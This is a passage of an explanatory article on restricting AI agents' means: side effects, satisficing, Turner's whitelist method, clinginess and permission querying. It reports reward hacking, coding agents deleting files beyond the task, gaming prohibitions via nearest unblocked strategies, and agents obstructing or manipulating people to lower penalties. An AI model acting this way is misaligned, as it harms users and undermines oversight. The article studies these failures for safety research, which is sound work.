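# Restricting how an AI agent may reach its goal: whitelists, familiar behaviour and approval of actions

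## Why a target says nothing about how it is reached

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a score for the result. Designers mostly steer agents through this score, rewarding the outcome they want and leaving the agent to work out how to reach it. Other proposals restrict how the agent may reach the outcome. Some give it a list of permitted changes or actions. Others keep it close to behaviour that people have demonstrated, or have it take whichever action a human overseer would rate highest. AI safety researchers worked out most of these ideas between 2014 and 2019, when the agents existed only in small simulated worlds or on paper. Related ideas now appear in the permission systems of software agents that edit files, send email and run commands on people's computers.

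### The box and the vase

The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, and the quickest route goes through the vase, it will probably knock the vase over.

This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. The state is the position and condition of the robot, the box, the vase and everything else in the room. An action is a single move, and a plan is a series of actions, such as ten pushes straight ahead. A policy is more general than a plan. It is a rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in every state the robot could encounter, including one where somebody has moved the box partway through the task. The score for moving the box is a proxy reward because it only approximates the true objective, which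 is what the designers want. The true objective includes an intact vase, even though nobody wrote that down. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that was not part of the task.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point when a box arrives and loses 0.01 for every step. The direct route takes 10 steps, breaks a vase and scores 0.90. The route around the vase takes 14 steps and scores 0.86. A robot that maximises its score therefore breaks the vase to gain 0.04. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the general point that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on the task.

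*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, scores agents separately on the proxy reward and the true objective. In one environment, modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent can push a box to where it can't be retrieved. The agent's reward doesn't penalise this, but a performance score hidden from the agent drops by 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner.

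The robot with the vase still delivers the box, but sometimes an agent earns the reward without doing the job at all, as when a cleaning robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess closes its eyes. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A commenter on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, relayed a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to bring about the state it recognised. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot.

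Software agents also cause side effects of the vase kind. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that would append one file to another and renumber the lines, without appending the same text twice if it was run again. An agent met this condition by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to modify. On 150 tasks of this sort, leading coding agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, did the requested work 95% of the time, but did it without the harm being tested for only 37% of the time. The 37% figure does not estimate performance on ordinary work, because the tasks were selected for harm. The researchers had a model reword coding tasks until an agent both finished the job and caused damage, then kept the 150 best of 1,046 such cases. However, they found those cases using weaker models than the ones they later tested, so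 greater capability had not eliminated the problem.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a lower figure for office work. It covers 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and counts any other change as a violation. Across eleven models, 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal also contained a violation. However, the scoring treats the goal as met on every ambiguous task, where the agent should ask a question first. Without those tasks, the figure falls to 4.1% (60 of 1,477 runs). Many of the violations are mild. For example, when a user asked for a reply to a client's complaint about timeouts, four of the eleven models also added a comment to the linked internal ticket, which the user had not asked for but a colleague might welcome.

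### Asking for less

If maximising the score makes the robot break the vase, letting it accept any plan that scores well enough can allow other plans but does not rule that one out. Let *R(p)* be the score of plan *p* and *t* the target. The acceptable plans are those with *R(p)* ≥ *t*. Lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.80 makes the way round acceptable, but the plan through the vase still scores 0.90, so it remains acceptable too. Any plan that meets a target also meets every lower one, so lowering the target can add acceptable plans but never remove one. With the lower target, the robot can avoid the vase, but whether it does depends on how it picks among the acceptable plans, which the target does not specify.

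A lower target does help against one kind of strategy. Amodei and colleagues note that a cap on reward can stop an agent from pursuing a small chance of an enormous payoff, because the cap removes that payoff. They add that a cap can't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, a trick that works without an extreme score.

Moral philosophers found the same problem in satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* retells a counterexample from Tim Mulgan. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. A bystander could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man called Bob so that his body falls there. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, achieving roughly 90% of the good available. If 90% is good enough, the view permits the murder, even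 though the bystander could have used the sandbag.

Adding a maximum to the minimum target does little to restrict how the agent reaches it. The SatisfIA project designs agents that aim for a range of outcomes, called an aspiration, instead of as much as possible. In the room with the vase, a range from 0.80 to 0.95 contains both plans. The project's designers see an opportunity in this, because the agent can use further safety criteria to choose among the many plans inside the range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) takes the same approach, using other criteria to choose among policies whose expected total falls in the aspiration set. Those criteria have to take the vase into account, since the range does not.

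An agent given a modest task may still use extreme means. The Arbital page uses the example of an agent told to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. The agent could comply by using poisonous paint or by running over people who stand between it and a car. It could also build self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is painted.

### Where a restriction can act

One option is to restrict changes in the world, whatever action causes them. A rule that nothing in the room may go from whole to broken protects the vase and also the lamp that nobody thought of. Alexander Turner's 2018 whitelist works this way. The drawback is that it requires a way to predict or detect the changes.

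A rule about single actions, such as a limit on how hard a robot may push, is easier to check because each action can be checked before it happens, without predicting its effects. But a gentle push that is harmless in an empty corridor could break a vase if one is nearby. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, draws a distinction long used in robotics between limits on the state, such as a car staying in its lane, and limits on the inputs, such as how hard a motor may work.

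Designers can also limit how far an agent's behaviour may stray from what is familiar. Suppose they have demonstrations, such as recordings of people carrying boxes across rooms. People walk round vases, so a robot that stays close to the recordings will tend to do so too, even if nobody has mentioned vases. The familiar behaviour it stays close to is called the base policy, and is usually a model trained to imitate the demonstrations. In the Arbital page's example, a conservative planner that has seen people make burritos would make one by cooking rather than by using nanotechnology.

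Finally, the restriction can be part of the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring few percent of a base policy's actions instead of taking the single best action it can find. An approval-directed agent takes the action that its overseer (the person or system judging its actions) would rate highest before anyone has seen the outcome. In a comment on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano said such an agent would treat the order to paint the cars as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of.

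### Forbidden or penalised

A restriction at any of these places can be hard or soft. *Safe Learning in Robotics* expresses a constraint as a number *c* that should stay at or below zero. A hard constraint requires *c* ≤ 0 at every step. A probabilistic constraint requires this with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint lets *c* exceed zero but penalizes the excess in the objective.

In the room, a soft restriction subtracts a penalty λ for a broken vase. The plan through the vase then scores 0.90 − λ against 0.86 for the way round, so any penalty above 0.04 protects the vase. If the furniture is rearranged so that the way round takes 60 steps and scores 0.40, the penalty has to exceed 0.50, and a penalty of 0.10 that worked before is now too small. Under a hard rule, the robot goes round the vase in both layouts. If there is no way round, the hard rule makes the robot leave the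 box where it is, whereas under the soft rule it can still break the vase and take the penalty.

Whether hard or soft constraints are better depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits, and warns that they need accurate models and make the system conservative. It considers soft constraints suitable for exploration in simulation, for preferences and for mistakes the system can recover from. It recommends using both, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter once the system is running.

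### Listing what is allowed

The most direct way to save the vase is to forbid the robot to break it, but Amodei and colleagues point out that there are "many different kinds of 'vase'". The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that the gaps in such a list are worse than random oversights, because the agent's own search leads it to them. In its example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. The AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, then to run advertisements so that people take it voluntarily. Each time, the new best plan is the old one with the smallest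 change that escapes the latest penalty.

The argument applies only if the agent is searching for whatever serves its goal, so that plans similar to a blocked one look good for the same reason the blocked one did. The domain must also be too complex for anyone to check every similar plan. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can be certain that no other square is equivalent to it, but a designer who forbids an action in an office or a computer network cannot be certain that no other action is equivalent.

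A whitelist sets out what an agent may do, and everything else is forbidden, penalised or referred to a person. Computer security has long controlled access to files in this way. Whitelists and lists of forbidden actions will both have gaps, but the consequences differ. A robot carrying a box may break a lamp if its list of forbidden actions omits that, whereas a robot whose whitelist omits opening doors will stop at a door, and somebody will have to carry the box. In *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, hopes that an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". Gaps in a whitelist are also easier to find, because people complain the same day if a robot is stuck at a door, while a missing prohibition can go unnoticed until the damage is done.

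The hope that a whitelist will prevent harm depends on two conditions. Everything on the list must be harmless in whatever order, quantity and setting the agent uses it. The list's terms must also be able to describe the harm, because a list that covers only objects cannot prevent the loss of a secret.

Christiano drew a different lesson from the heroin story. In the discussion under the page, he agreed that maximising a goal minus some ad hoc exclusions "looks totally doomed", but took this as a reason not to build agents that maximise an explicitly defined goal. The reply was that agents built on approval would probably also end up maximising over a rich space once someone spelled out their design.

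### Capability cost and leaks

Restricting an agent can make it less useful in three ways. The agent may do worse at the true objective, like a robot that takes 30 steps because it must stay a metre away from all furniture, when a 14-step route would also have left the vase intact. Some tasks may become impossible, like the delivery behind the closed door. Or people may have to spend time answering the agent's requests. The first problem has long been known in control engineering. According to *Safe Learning in Robotics*, controllers that guarantee safety in the worst case usually perform poorly because they prioritise a wide safety margin over the task.

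*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures how language-model agents perform when required to ask before acting. Three models were told to stop and ask before changing anything the user had not named or anything that outsiders would see. Unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71%, and the share of goals reached fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks with violations fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, and the share of goals reached fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. This drop in goals reached is equivalent to about 19 of the 70 unambiguous tasks, more than a quarter, because the benchmark always counts ambiguous tasks as successes. The benchmark does not simulate a full follow-up conversation, so in a real office much of this loss would presumably become minutes someone spends answering the agent's questions.

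A leak is a way to obey the wording of a restriction and still produce the kind of outcome it was meant to prevent. Stricter enforcement can prevent violations but not leaks, because an agent that uses a leak breaks no rule. Amodei and colleagues give an example with the vase. To keep a robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, one might penalise it for its influence, meaning how much it could change its surroundings. Under a naive version of that penalty, the robot can improve its score by smashing the vase straight away, because a broken vase is one fewer thing it could break later.

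## Whitelists of allowed changes in the world

A designer who can't list every kind of vase might instead penalise an agent for changing anything at all. AI safety researchers call such a penalty an impact measure. A crude one adds up how far every particle is from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This measure penalises preventing damage as much as causing it, because the distance between a whole vase and a broken one is the same in either direction. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction. The rescue counts as a change, so the agent has an incentive to break the vase after collecting the reward, which puts the world back on its original course.

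Alexander Turner's whitelist method, which he published in June 2018 as TurnTrout, penalises changes according to their kind instead of their amount. Designers list a few acceptable kinds, and the agent receives a penalty for any other. The penalty is subtracted from the reward for the task.

### From beliefs about objects to a penalty

The agent first divides what it perceives into objects. Because its sensors are unreliable, it keeps a probability distribution over what each object might be. In Turner's example, one object is a chair with probability 0.5, a phone with probability 0.3 and a computer with probability 0.2.

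The designers then show the agent recordings of acceptable behaviour. Whenever an object in a recording changes from one class to another, that pair of classes goes on the whitelist. A recording of someone baking, for example, adds dough → bread.

While the agent works, it compares its beliefs about each object before and after each step. If probability has moved between two classes and the list doesn't contain that pair, the agent pays a penalty proportional to the amount that moved. Let *R(s, a, s′)* be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*, and let *W* be the whitelist. The agent then learns from a modified reward:

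*R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)*

Before a robot carrying a box collides with a vase, it gives the object in its path a probability of 0.95 of being a vase and 0.05 of being shards. Afterwards the two figures have swapped, so 0.90 of probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". If the penalty is λ per unit of probability moved, the total penalty is 0.90λ. The plan through the vase scored 0.04 more than the way round, so λ has to exceed 0.04/0.90, or about 0.044, to protect the vase. With a worse camera, the robot's probability for "vase" might fall only from 0.80 to 0.20. The penalty would then be 0.60λ, and λ would have to exceed about 0.067. Moving the box adds no penalty in either case, because the robot still classifies it as a box.

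With more than two classes, the designers also need a rule for deciding which class lost probability to which. Suppose a kitchen robot can't tell whether an object is a vase or an egg, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Later it gives 0.5 to "shards" and 0.5 to "omelette". If the whitelist contains egg → omelette, the sensible interpretation is that the egg became an omelette and the vase became shards, which leaves 0.5 to penalise, for vase → shards. But the same numbers also fit the egg becoming shards and the vase becoming an omelette, which leaves 1.0 to penalise.

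This is a soft restriction, and Turner counted that as an advantage. An agent under an absolute ban on unlisted changes would do anything to avoid one. His agent can accept a small unlisted change in return for a large reward, and it can still act when every available plan breaks something.

### Direction and chaining

Each entry on the whitelist allows a change in one direction only. Designers can allow shards → vase, so that a robot may repair things, without allowing vase → shards. The particle measure can't make this distinction. One commenter on Turner's post called the one-way rule a very important property, because it separates causing an irreversible event from preventing one.

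Turner also describes the whitelist as provably closed under chaining, meaning that if it contains *a → b* and *b → c*, an agent may turn an *a* into a *c*. Another commenter pointed out that this holds only if the agent can go through *b*, which may be much harder than going directly. A direct change would still incur the penalty unless the designers added *a → c* to the list, which a simple program can do for every chain. Turner agreed about the extra difficulty and said his point was about preferences, namely that people who accept both steps should not object to the overall change.

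That is doubtful when the two steps come from different recordings. One recording might show an office worker cutting the spine off a book to scan it, which adds book → loose pages. Another might show someone recycling old printouts, which adds loose pages → pulp. Together they allow a robot to pulp a library's books, though nobody approved of that combination. Each step was acceptable in its recording because of circumstances that the classes leave out, such as having a scan of the book or no further use for the printouts.

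A list of separate pairs also grows quickly. With 100 classes there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and recordings will show only a few of them. Turner illustrates a benefit of whitelisting with an agent that has a can of blue spray paint and is asked to find the shortest path of blue tiles. The agent may paint red tiles blue to make a shorter path, and a whitelist without red tile → blue tile penalises this form of reward hacking. But if the designers want a robot that can paint any tile any colour, they need 20 entries for just five colours.

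One remedy is to have the agent generalise from a few colours to the rest. A commenter asked how an agent that generalised this way about tiles could avoid doing the same with traffic lights, where permission to turn a red light green should not imply permission to turn a green light red. Turner replied that he didn't see how to expect the agent to generalise reasonably here, though he wasn't sure how much it mattered.

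### Distance to the nearest allowed change

Turner's second version replaces classes with positions in a latent space. This is a space in which a trained model represents each object as a point, *z*, and in which similar objects ought to lie close together. A change is then a move from one point to another, and the whitelist holds the start and end points of the changes in the recordings. For an observed change from *z₁* to *z₂*, Turner suggests this measure of how far it is from anything allowed:

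*D(z₁, z₂) = min [ d(z₁, p) + d(z₂, q) ]*, over all listed changes *p → q*

Here *d* is straight-line distance. The agent finds the listed change whose start and end lie closest to those of the observed change, and adds the two distances.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, and the only listed change is painting a red tile blue, which takes it from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Painting an orange tile blue, which takes it from (1, 0) to (4, 0), gives *D* = 1 + 0 = 1. The robot's penalty for this is small, even though no recording shows an orange tile. Painting a blue tile red gives 4 + 4 = 8, so the measure distinguishes a change from its reverse. Breaking a vase at (0, 5) into shards at (4, 9) gives 5 + 9 = 14.

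The formula measures how unfamiliar a change is, and takes little account of how large it is. A scratch that moves the vase from (0, 5) to (0, 5.1) scores about 11.5, not far below the 14 for smashing it. An agent choosing between scratching the vase and smashing it therefore has little reason to prefer the scratch. Designers could add a term for the size of the change, but a small movement in the space could still matter a lot to the vase's owner. Turner was unsure whether distances in a latent space would match people's sense of which changes are alike.

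Adding a change to the whitelist can also reduce the penalty for similar changes, including any harmful ones that the model places nearby. This is because *D* is a minimum over the listed changes, so a new entry can lower it but never raise it. An agent searching for high scores will tend to find those harmful changes, just as it finds the nearest way around a prohibition.

### A test in 100 small worlds

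Turner tested the class-based version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five squares by five. The agent received more reward the faster it reached a goal square, with no penalty for breaking objects on the way. He compared an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each state, with the same agent plus a whitelist. To imitate imperfect vision, he drew the probability that the agent assigned to an object's true class from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8. He repeated the test with eight standard deviations, from 0 to 0.175.

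The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases at every noise level. At reasonable levels of noise, the agent with the whitelist finished all 100 worlds without breaking anything. With more noise, it failed up to 10 of the 100 worlds, while the ordinary agent failed none. The whitelist therefore made the agent less capable when it could not be sure what it was looking at, but the agent failed as Turner had hoped, by leaving tasks unfinished rather than breaking vases.

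The result shows that the calculation lets a learner avoid damage that its task reward ignores, even with unreliable perception. It gives little evidence of how often the method would fail elsewhere. Even in grids of exactly this type, 100 worlds without an accident are compatible with a true accident rate of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, the test contained only harm that the agent's classes could describe. A vase in a grid world is either whole or broken, and the agent cannot break it slowly or get somebody else to break it.

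### Harm that leaves the classes intact

Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the drive is still a hard drive. Turner gives this example and says it isn't clear how to represent such losses sensibly, even in a latent space. A whitelist of class changes would also miss a robot throwing a book onto a roof, since the book is still a book. When a commenter pointed out that objects could end up out of reach, Turner said he hadn't thought of it. He hoped that most harmful movements would lead to a change of class later, as when a person ends up in space without protection.

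Other harms affect only what people know or believe. A robot that tidies a desk may damage none of the papers but leave their owner unable to find them. In her talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith calls side effects on knowledge and belief a largely unacknowledged threat to AI safety, since research has mostly dealt with physical damage. She and her colleagues have extended one method for avoiding physical side effects so that, in certain cases, it also avoids some epistemic ones.

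Adding classes such as "readable drive" and "erased drive" would close one gap at a time, and designers would again have to anticipate particular harms, which the whitelist was supposed to make unnecessary. But Turner's assumption doesn't require a class for every harm, only a set of classes that most harms eventually affect. For example, an agent that polluted a river might incur no penalty until the fish died.

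### Slow damage and damage out of sight

Turner's agent discounts each shift in its beliefs by the probability that sensor noise caused it. Without this discount, it would incur a penalty for every flicker of the camera. But Turner points out that the discount lets the agent avoid the penalty by spreading a side effect over a long time. A fall of 0.90 in a robot's belief in "vase" in one step is clearly damage, but if the robot wears the vase away so that the belief falls by 0.01 on each of 90 steps, every shift looks like noise and the total penalty may be close to zero.

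Turner expected this problem to disappear in an advanced agent with noise-free beliefs. A designer could also compare the agent's beliefs with those it held at the start of the task, which would detect the slow damage. But on a long task, this comparison would also penalize the agent for milk going sour and flowers wilting.

Penalising changes in belief also penalises learning. Suppose a robot in a dark room considers an object on the floor equally likely to be a vase or shards. It switches on the light and sees shards. A probability of 0.5 has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the robot is penalised, although the vase broke yesterday. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that this gives the robot an incentive to learn as little as possible. Turner had noticed this too, and attributed it to the separate problem of getting agents to want accurate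 beliefs in the first place.

An agent may also avoid a penalty by looking away while a change happens. If a robot nudges a vase towards the edge of a table, turns round and later finds shards on the floor, it may treat them as a new object. It then has no earlier belief about that object to compare with, so it registers no change. Turner ranked this as the easiest of his problems because software that tracks objects already existed, but the agent must also understand that things go on happening when it isn't watching. Demski also pointed out that if the penalty covers only the immediate effects of an action, every vase can fall over without penalty once the agent has finished.

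### When the agent redraws its objects

The whitelist depends on how the agent divides the world into objects, known as its ontology. In Turner's example, the whitelist doesn't contain floor → tiles, so the agent is penalised for breaking up a tiled floor. As the agent learns more, it may come to see the floor as separate tiles. Removing one then leaves a tile where there was a tile before, so the penalty disappears even though the agent wasn't looking for a way around the rule.

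He said the method assumes that the world divides into discrete objects, though it's hard to say what object the sky is. It also assumes that the agent doesn't need to recognise a forest, its trees and their bark all at once, and that the classes stay as they were when the designers made the list. He didn't claim that these assumptions hold, and he thought it would be difficult to prove that a list kept its meaning after a change of ontology, even if someone knew exactly how the old objects corresponded to the new.

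A commenter doubted that designers could identify any one part of an AI system as its ontology. A separate recognition program with fixed classes avoids that problem, since nothing the agent learns can alter it. But the agent may then know much more about the room than its penalty reflects, and can exploit whatever the program fails to recognise in its plans.

### Clinginess

The flaws described so far let an agent cause harm without being penalized. The most serious problem Turner found is that an agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause, because the penalty depends on what happened to the objects, even if somebody else did it. He called an agent clingy if it prevents other people from having effects as well as avoiding them itself.

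In the room with the vase, suppose a visitor has a 30% chance of knocking the vase over while the robot works. With λ = 0.2, the penalty for a broken vase is 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the expected penalty is 0.054. The robot could lock the visitor out, which would take two extra steps and reduce its reward by 0.02. Taking the careful route without locking the door gives an expected reward of 0.86 − 0.054 = 0.806, while locking the door first gives 0.84, so the robot locks the door. It receives no penalty for restricting the visitor's freedom, because neither the door nor the visitor changes class.

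Natural changes have the same effect as the visitor. Fruit rots, paint peels and people grow old, and an agent can improve its score by stopping any of these changes that are not on the list. Turner warned that if the penalty is large relative to the reward for the task, the easiest way to score well may be to put the relevant objects into some form of protected stasis and do the task around them. He gave the example of an agent that cures diseases. Curing a patient is on the list, but patients who live longer break more things, so a clingy agent might cure people of cancer and then put them in stasis. Demski imagined a very capable agent that spread impact-reducing measures through all the space it could ever reach.

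Clinginess undermines Turner's claim that an incomplete whitelist makes an agent miss opportunities but doesn't make it less safe. Suppose the designers forget to include apple → apple core. A robot on its own would at worst be unable to prepare some dish, but a robot in a house with people would have a reason to hide the fruit bowl. The agent gains by preventing any harmless change missing from the list, so a shorter list gives it an incentive to obstruct more of other people's ordinary behaviour. Turner's claim holds where the agent is the only source of change and its classes cover the possible harms. Turner made a similar point in the discussion, saying that whitelisting seemed "pretty close to what we want" with a single agent, but failed to count restricting other people's autonomy as a side effect.

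Other impact measures have the same fault. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018) found that some penalties give an agent an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including changes caused by other agents. The paper proposes a measure that compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a default state.

A whitelist can use a default too. Turner suggested a quota for each kind of change, equal to the number of times it would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The visitor is just as likely to break the vase without the robot there, so the robot no longer gains by locking the door. Rotting fruit stops mattering for the same reason. Researchers later proved, for a related measure, that this kind of default removes the incentive to interfere if the environment is deterministic.

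The quota fails when people respond to what the agent does. Suppose the robot's arrival startles the visitor, who drops a glass and breaks it. The glass would not have broken without the robot, so the breakage exceeds the quota, and the robot again does better by keeping the visitor away. A commenter described a larger case in which an AI develops a cure for cancer but keeps it secret, because thousands of doctors using it would be a change that would not have happened without the AI. Turner agreed that this could occur.

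### Turner's repair

Two weeks after the original post, Turner published a way to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. He imagined a machine and a human taking turns and asked which effects the machine was responsible for.

The quota subtracts what would have happened without the machine, which ignores the human's right to react to the machine. So Turner next tried a comparison in which the machine does nothing but the human acts as if it had carried out its plan. This works when each person's options stay the same. It fails if the machine pushes a vase to within the human's reach and the human then decides to smash it. In the comparison nobody has moved the vase, so the human can't smash it, and the damage is counted against the machine even though the human chose to cause it.

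Turner therefore made the comparison separately for each turn. The machine simulates following its plan through that turn and then stopping, and also simulates stopping one turn earlier. Effects that appear only in the first simulation are candidates for a penalty. This method would still penalize a machine that pushes a vase off a table and catches it, because in the simulation the machine stops before the catch and the vase breaks. Turner's final version penalizes only those candidates that also occur, at the same moment, when the machine completes its plan.

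The number of simulations rises in proportion to the number of turns and doesn't depend on the number of people. But the method assumes that the machine can identify every relevant person and perfectly predict what they and the rest of the world will do. A commenter worried about delayed effects, such as a vase breaking several steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Turner answered that the simulations continue far enough to catch this, but accepted that modelling such long chains was a lot to ask. He said he had wanted to see whether the problem had a solution even with unlimited computing power.

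According to Turner, the repair cures clinginess because the machine is no longer penalized for what the human does. But the machine can now get the human to do the damage. In the room with the vase, the robot might ask the visitor to shove everything out of its way, then take the direct route itself for the full 0.90. A more capable machine could threaten people. Turner concluded that the two faults trade off against each other, because a machine held responsible for everything gains by controlling people, while exempting it from responsibility for other people's actions lets it gain by using them.

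A better rule would have to distinguish a human who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons after the machine has done something innocent. Turner couldn't see how to do this without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and he wanted an impact measure to work without such judgements. He guessed that any solution might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. The method credits each participant with their average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined.

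*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* (2024) addresses a closely related question. It uses the Shapley value to divide the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents among those agents. The researchers tried this in a grid world with agents that used language models, and in a simulator of sepsis treatment. They aimed to explain decisions afterwards so that someone can be held accountable, which is easier than designing a penalty that a planning agent can't exploit.

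The Shapley value would probably not be enough for Turner's purpose. If a vase breaks only when the machine and the human both act, each contributes everything when joining second and nothing when joining first, so each is assigned half the responsibility. The machine's share is the same whether it held a gun or merely walked in. Both faults would also remain in a weaker form, because the machine could halve its penalty by involving a human and would still gain something by keeping humans away.

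### Household robots and more capable agents

Demski mainly objected to the approach as a whole. He thought whitelisting was useful for housecleaning robots but not obviously useful for a superintelligence, and that it would probably stop working somewhere between the two. He argued that any measure of impact has unintended ways to score low, and that a more intelligent agent will find more of them. He considered clinginess the most damning failure because a safeguard should at least do no harm when added to an AI that already has the right goals, and whitelisting would make such an AI interfere with everybody. He also feared that a large literature on keeping today's systems from breaking vases would give people a false sense of security.

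Turner accepted that the method did not scale and said his post had already acknowledged this. He compared it to an off switch, which can't make a dangerous AI safe either but is still worth having. He had deliberately assumed a convenient ontology to see which difficulties would remain, and only then discovered how central clinginess was. He also thought that an approach that works in a small case and then visibly fails could draw people who work on present-day systems into the harder problem. Demski later apologised for his tone but maintained that Turner should have presented the idea as exploration, not as a contribution to short-term safety.

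A whitelisted robot would have reasons to be clingy from its first day in a household, because people there cook, wear out furniture and drop things, although both sides treated the household robot as the easy case. The family is protected because the robot can do little to stop them beyond locking a door or hiding a bowl, and because they would soon notice. As agents gain more ways to influence people, the same penalty becomes more dangerous even if the list stays the same.

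Another commenter questioned whether avoiding side effects would have any long-term role. Orders such as "make money" or "win this war" can't be carried out without enormous side effects, so an agent would need a detailed understanding of which ones its user would accept, and an agent that had it wouldn't need a whitelist. Turner replied that designers may not know whether an agent has that understanding, and that he meant the penalty as a second line of defence for that case.

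### Why Turner gave up on listing effects

By September 2018 Turner had decided that it was a mistake to think about "effects on the world" at all. Any measure that identifies effects and then penalises them requires deciding whose effects they are, and both answers had failed. He proposed a different measure, attainable utility preservation. The agent considers a range of goals other than its own and estimates how well it could achieve each one if it took an action and if it did nothing. The measure penalises any difference, whether the agent's abilities have grown or shrunk. It penalises breaking a vase because that rules out goals that need an intact vase, and it penalises acquiring a great deal of power because that makes most goals easier.

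In 2019 he went further and argued that people's sense of impact depends mainly on how an event changes what they are able to achieve, rather than on how it changes the state of the world. He gave himself three minutes to think of events that matter a great deal although few objects change their identity, or the reverse. His answers included losing one's keys, being locked in a room and going blind. Conversely, rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach is a huge physical change that matters to no one.

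*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the newer measure in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to simple rules. These worlds are a harder test than a grid of 25 squares. The agent tried to preserve its ability to achieve one randomly generated goal, and it completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. The designers needed neither object classes nor recordings of acceptable changes. However, nobody can inspect a randomly generated goal to see which changes it will permit, whereas a person can read a whitelist entry such as dough → bread and decide whether to cross it out.

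## Asking permission for changes not on the list

Because people can read a whitelist, an agent can ask them to add to it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that obeys its whitelist strictly, works out which few additions would help it most, and asks the user about those.

Turner's whitelist holds changes from one class of object to another, while theirs holds features of the world, such as the robot's position, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The robot sorts the features into three groups. It may change the free ones, such as its own position, and must never change the locked ones, such as a vase the user has warned it about. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

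### Planning within the list

The robot first looks for the best policy that changes only free features. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve if the number of states is manageable. The unknowns are the quantities *x(s, a)*, the expected number of times the robot will take action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted by a factor γ. The robot chooses them to maximise its total reward:

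*maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)*

*subject to Σ x(s′, a′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a)* for every state *s′*

*and x(s, a) = 0* wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

Under the first constraint, the robot can only be in a state if it started there (δ is 1 for the starting state *s₀* and 0 for the others) or arrived from another state, with probability *T*. The second constraint, the whitelist, rules out every state in which something unlisted has changed, even briefly. If doors aren't listed, the robot may not open one and close it behind itself. The paper suggests a further category for features that the robot may change if it restores them by the end.

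### The house with the switch

In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through door 1, which is open, and then door 2, which is closed, with boxes between the two doors. The robot can move box 1 or box 2 aside or walk around all the boxes, but it doesn't know whether they hold anything fragile. The paper gives no distances, so the step counts below are invented, as is the last route.

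| Route | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 8 |
| Moving box 1 | box 1, door 2 | 12 |
| Moving box 2 | box 2, door 2 | 14 |
| Around the boxes | door 2 | 18 |
| Long detour | none | 30 |

Without asking anything, the robot takes the detour, so the capability cost of the restriction is 22 steps.

The house also contains a third box and a third door, but the robot need not ask about them, because its best route never changes them whatever the user permits. To find the features worth asking about, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free, and gets the carpet route. It then plans again with the carpet locked, which gives the route past box 1 and adds box 1 and door 2 to the relevant features. It keeps planning with different combinations of the relevant features locked until it finds no new ones.

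Four relevant features can be locked or unlocked in 16 combinations, but the robot can skip most of them. If the best plan with nothing locked changes only the carpet, then locking door 2 or a box doesn't change that plan. Skipping such cases leaves five planning problems instead of 16. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

### Which two things to ask about

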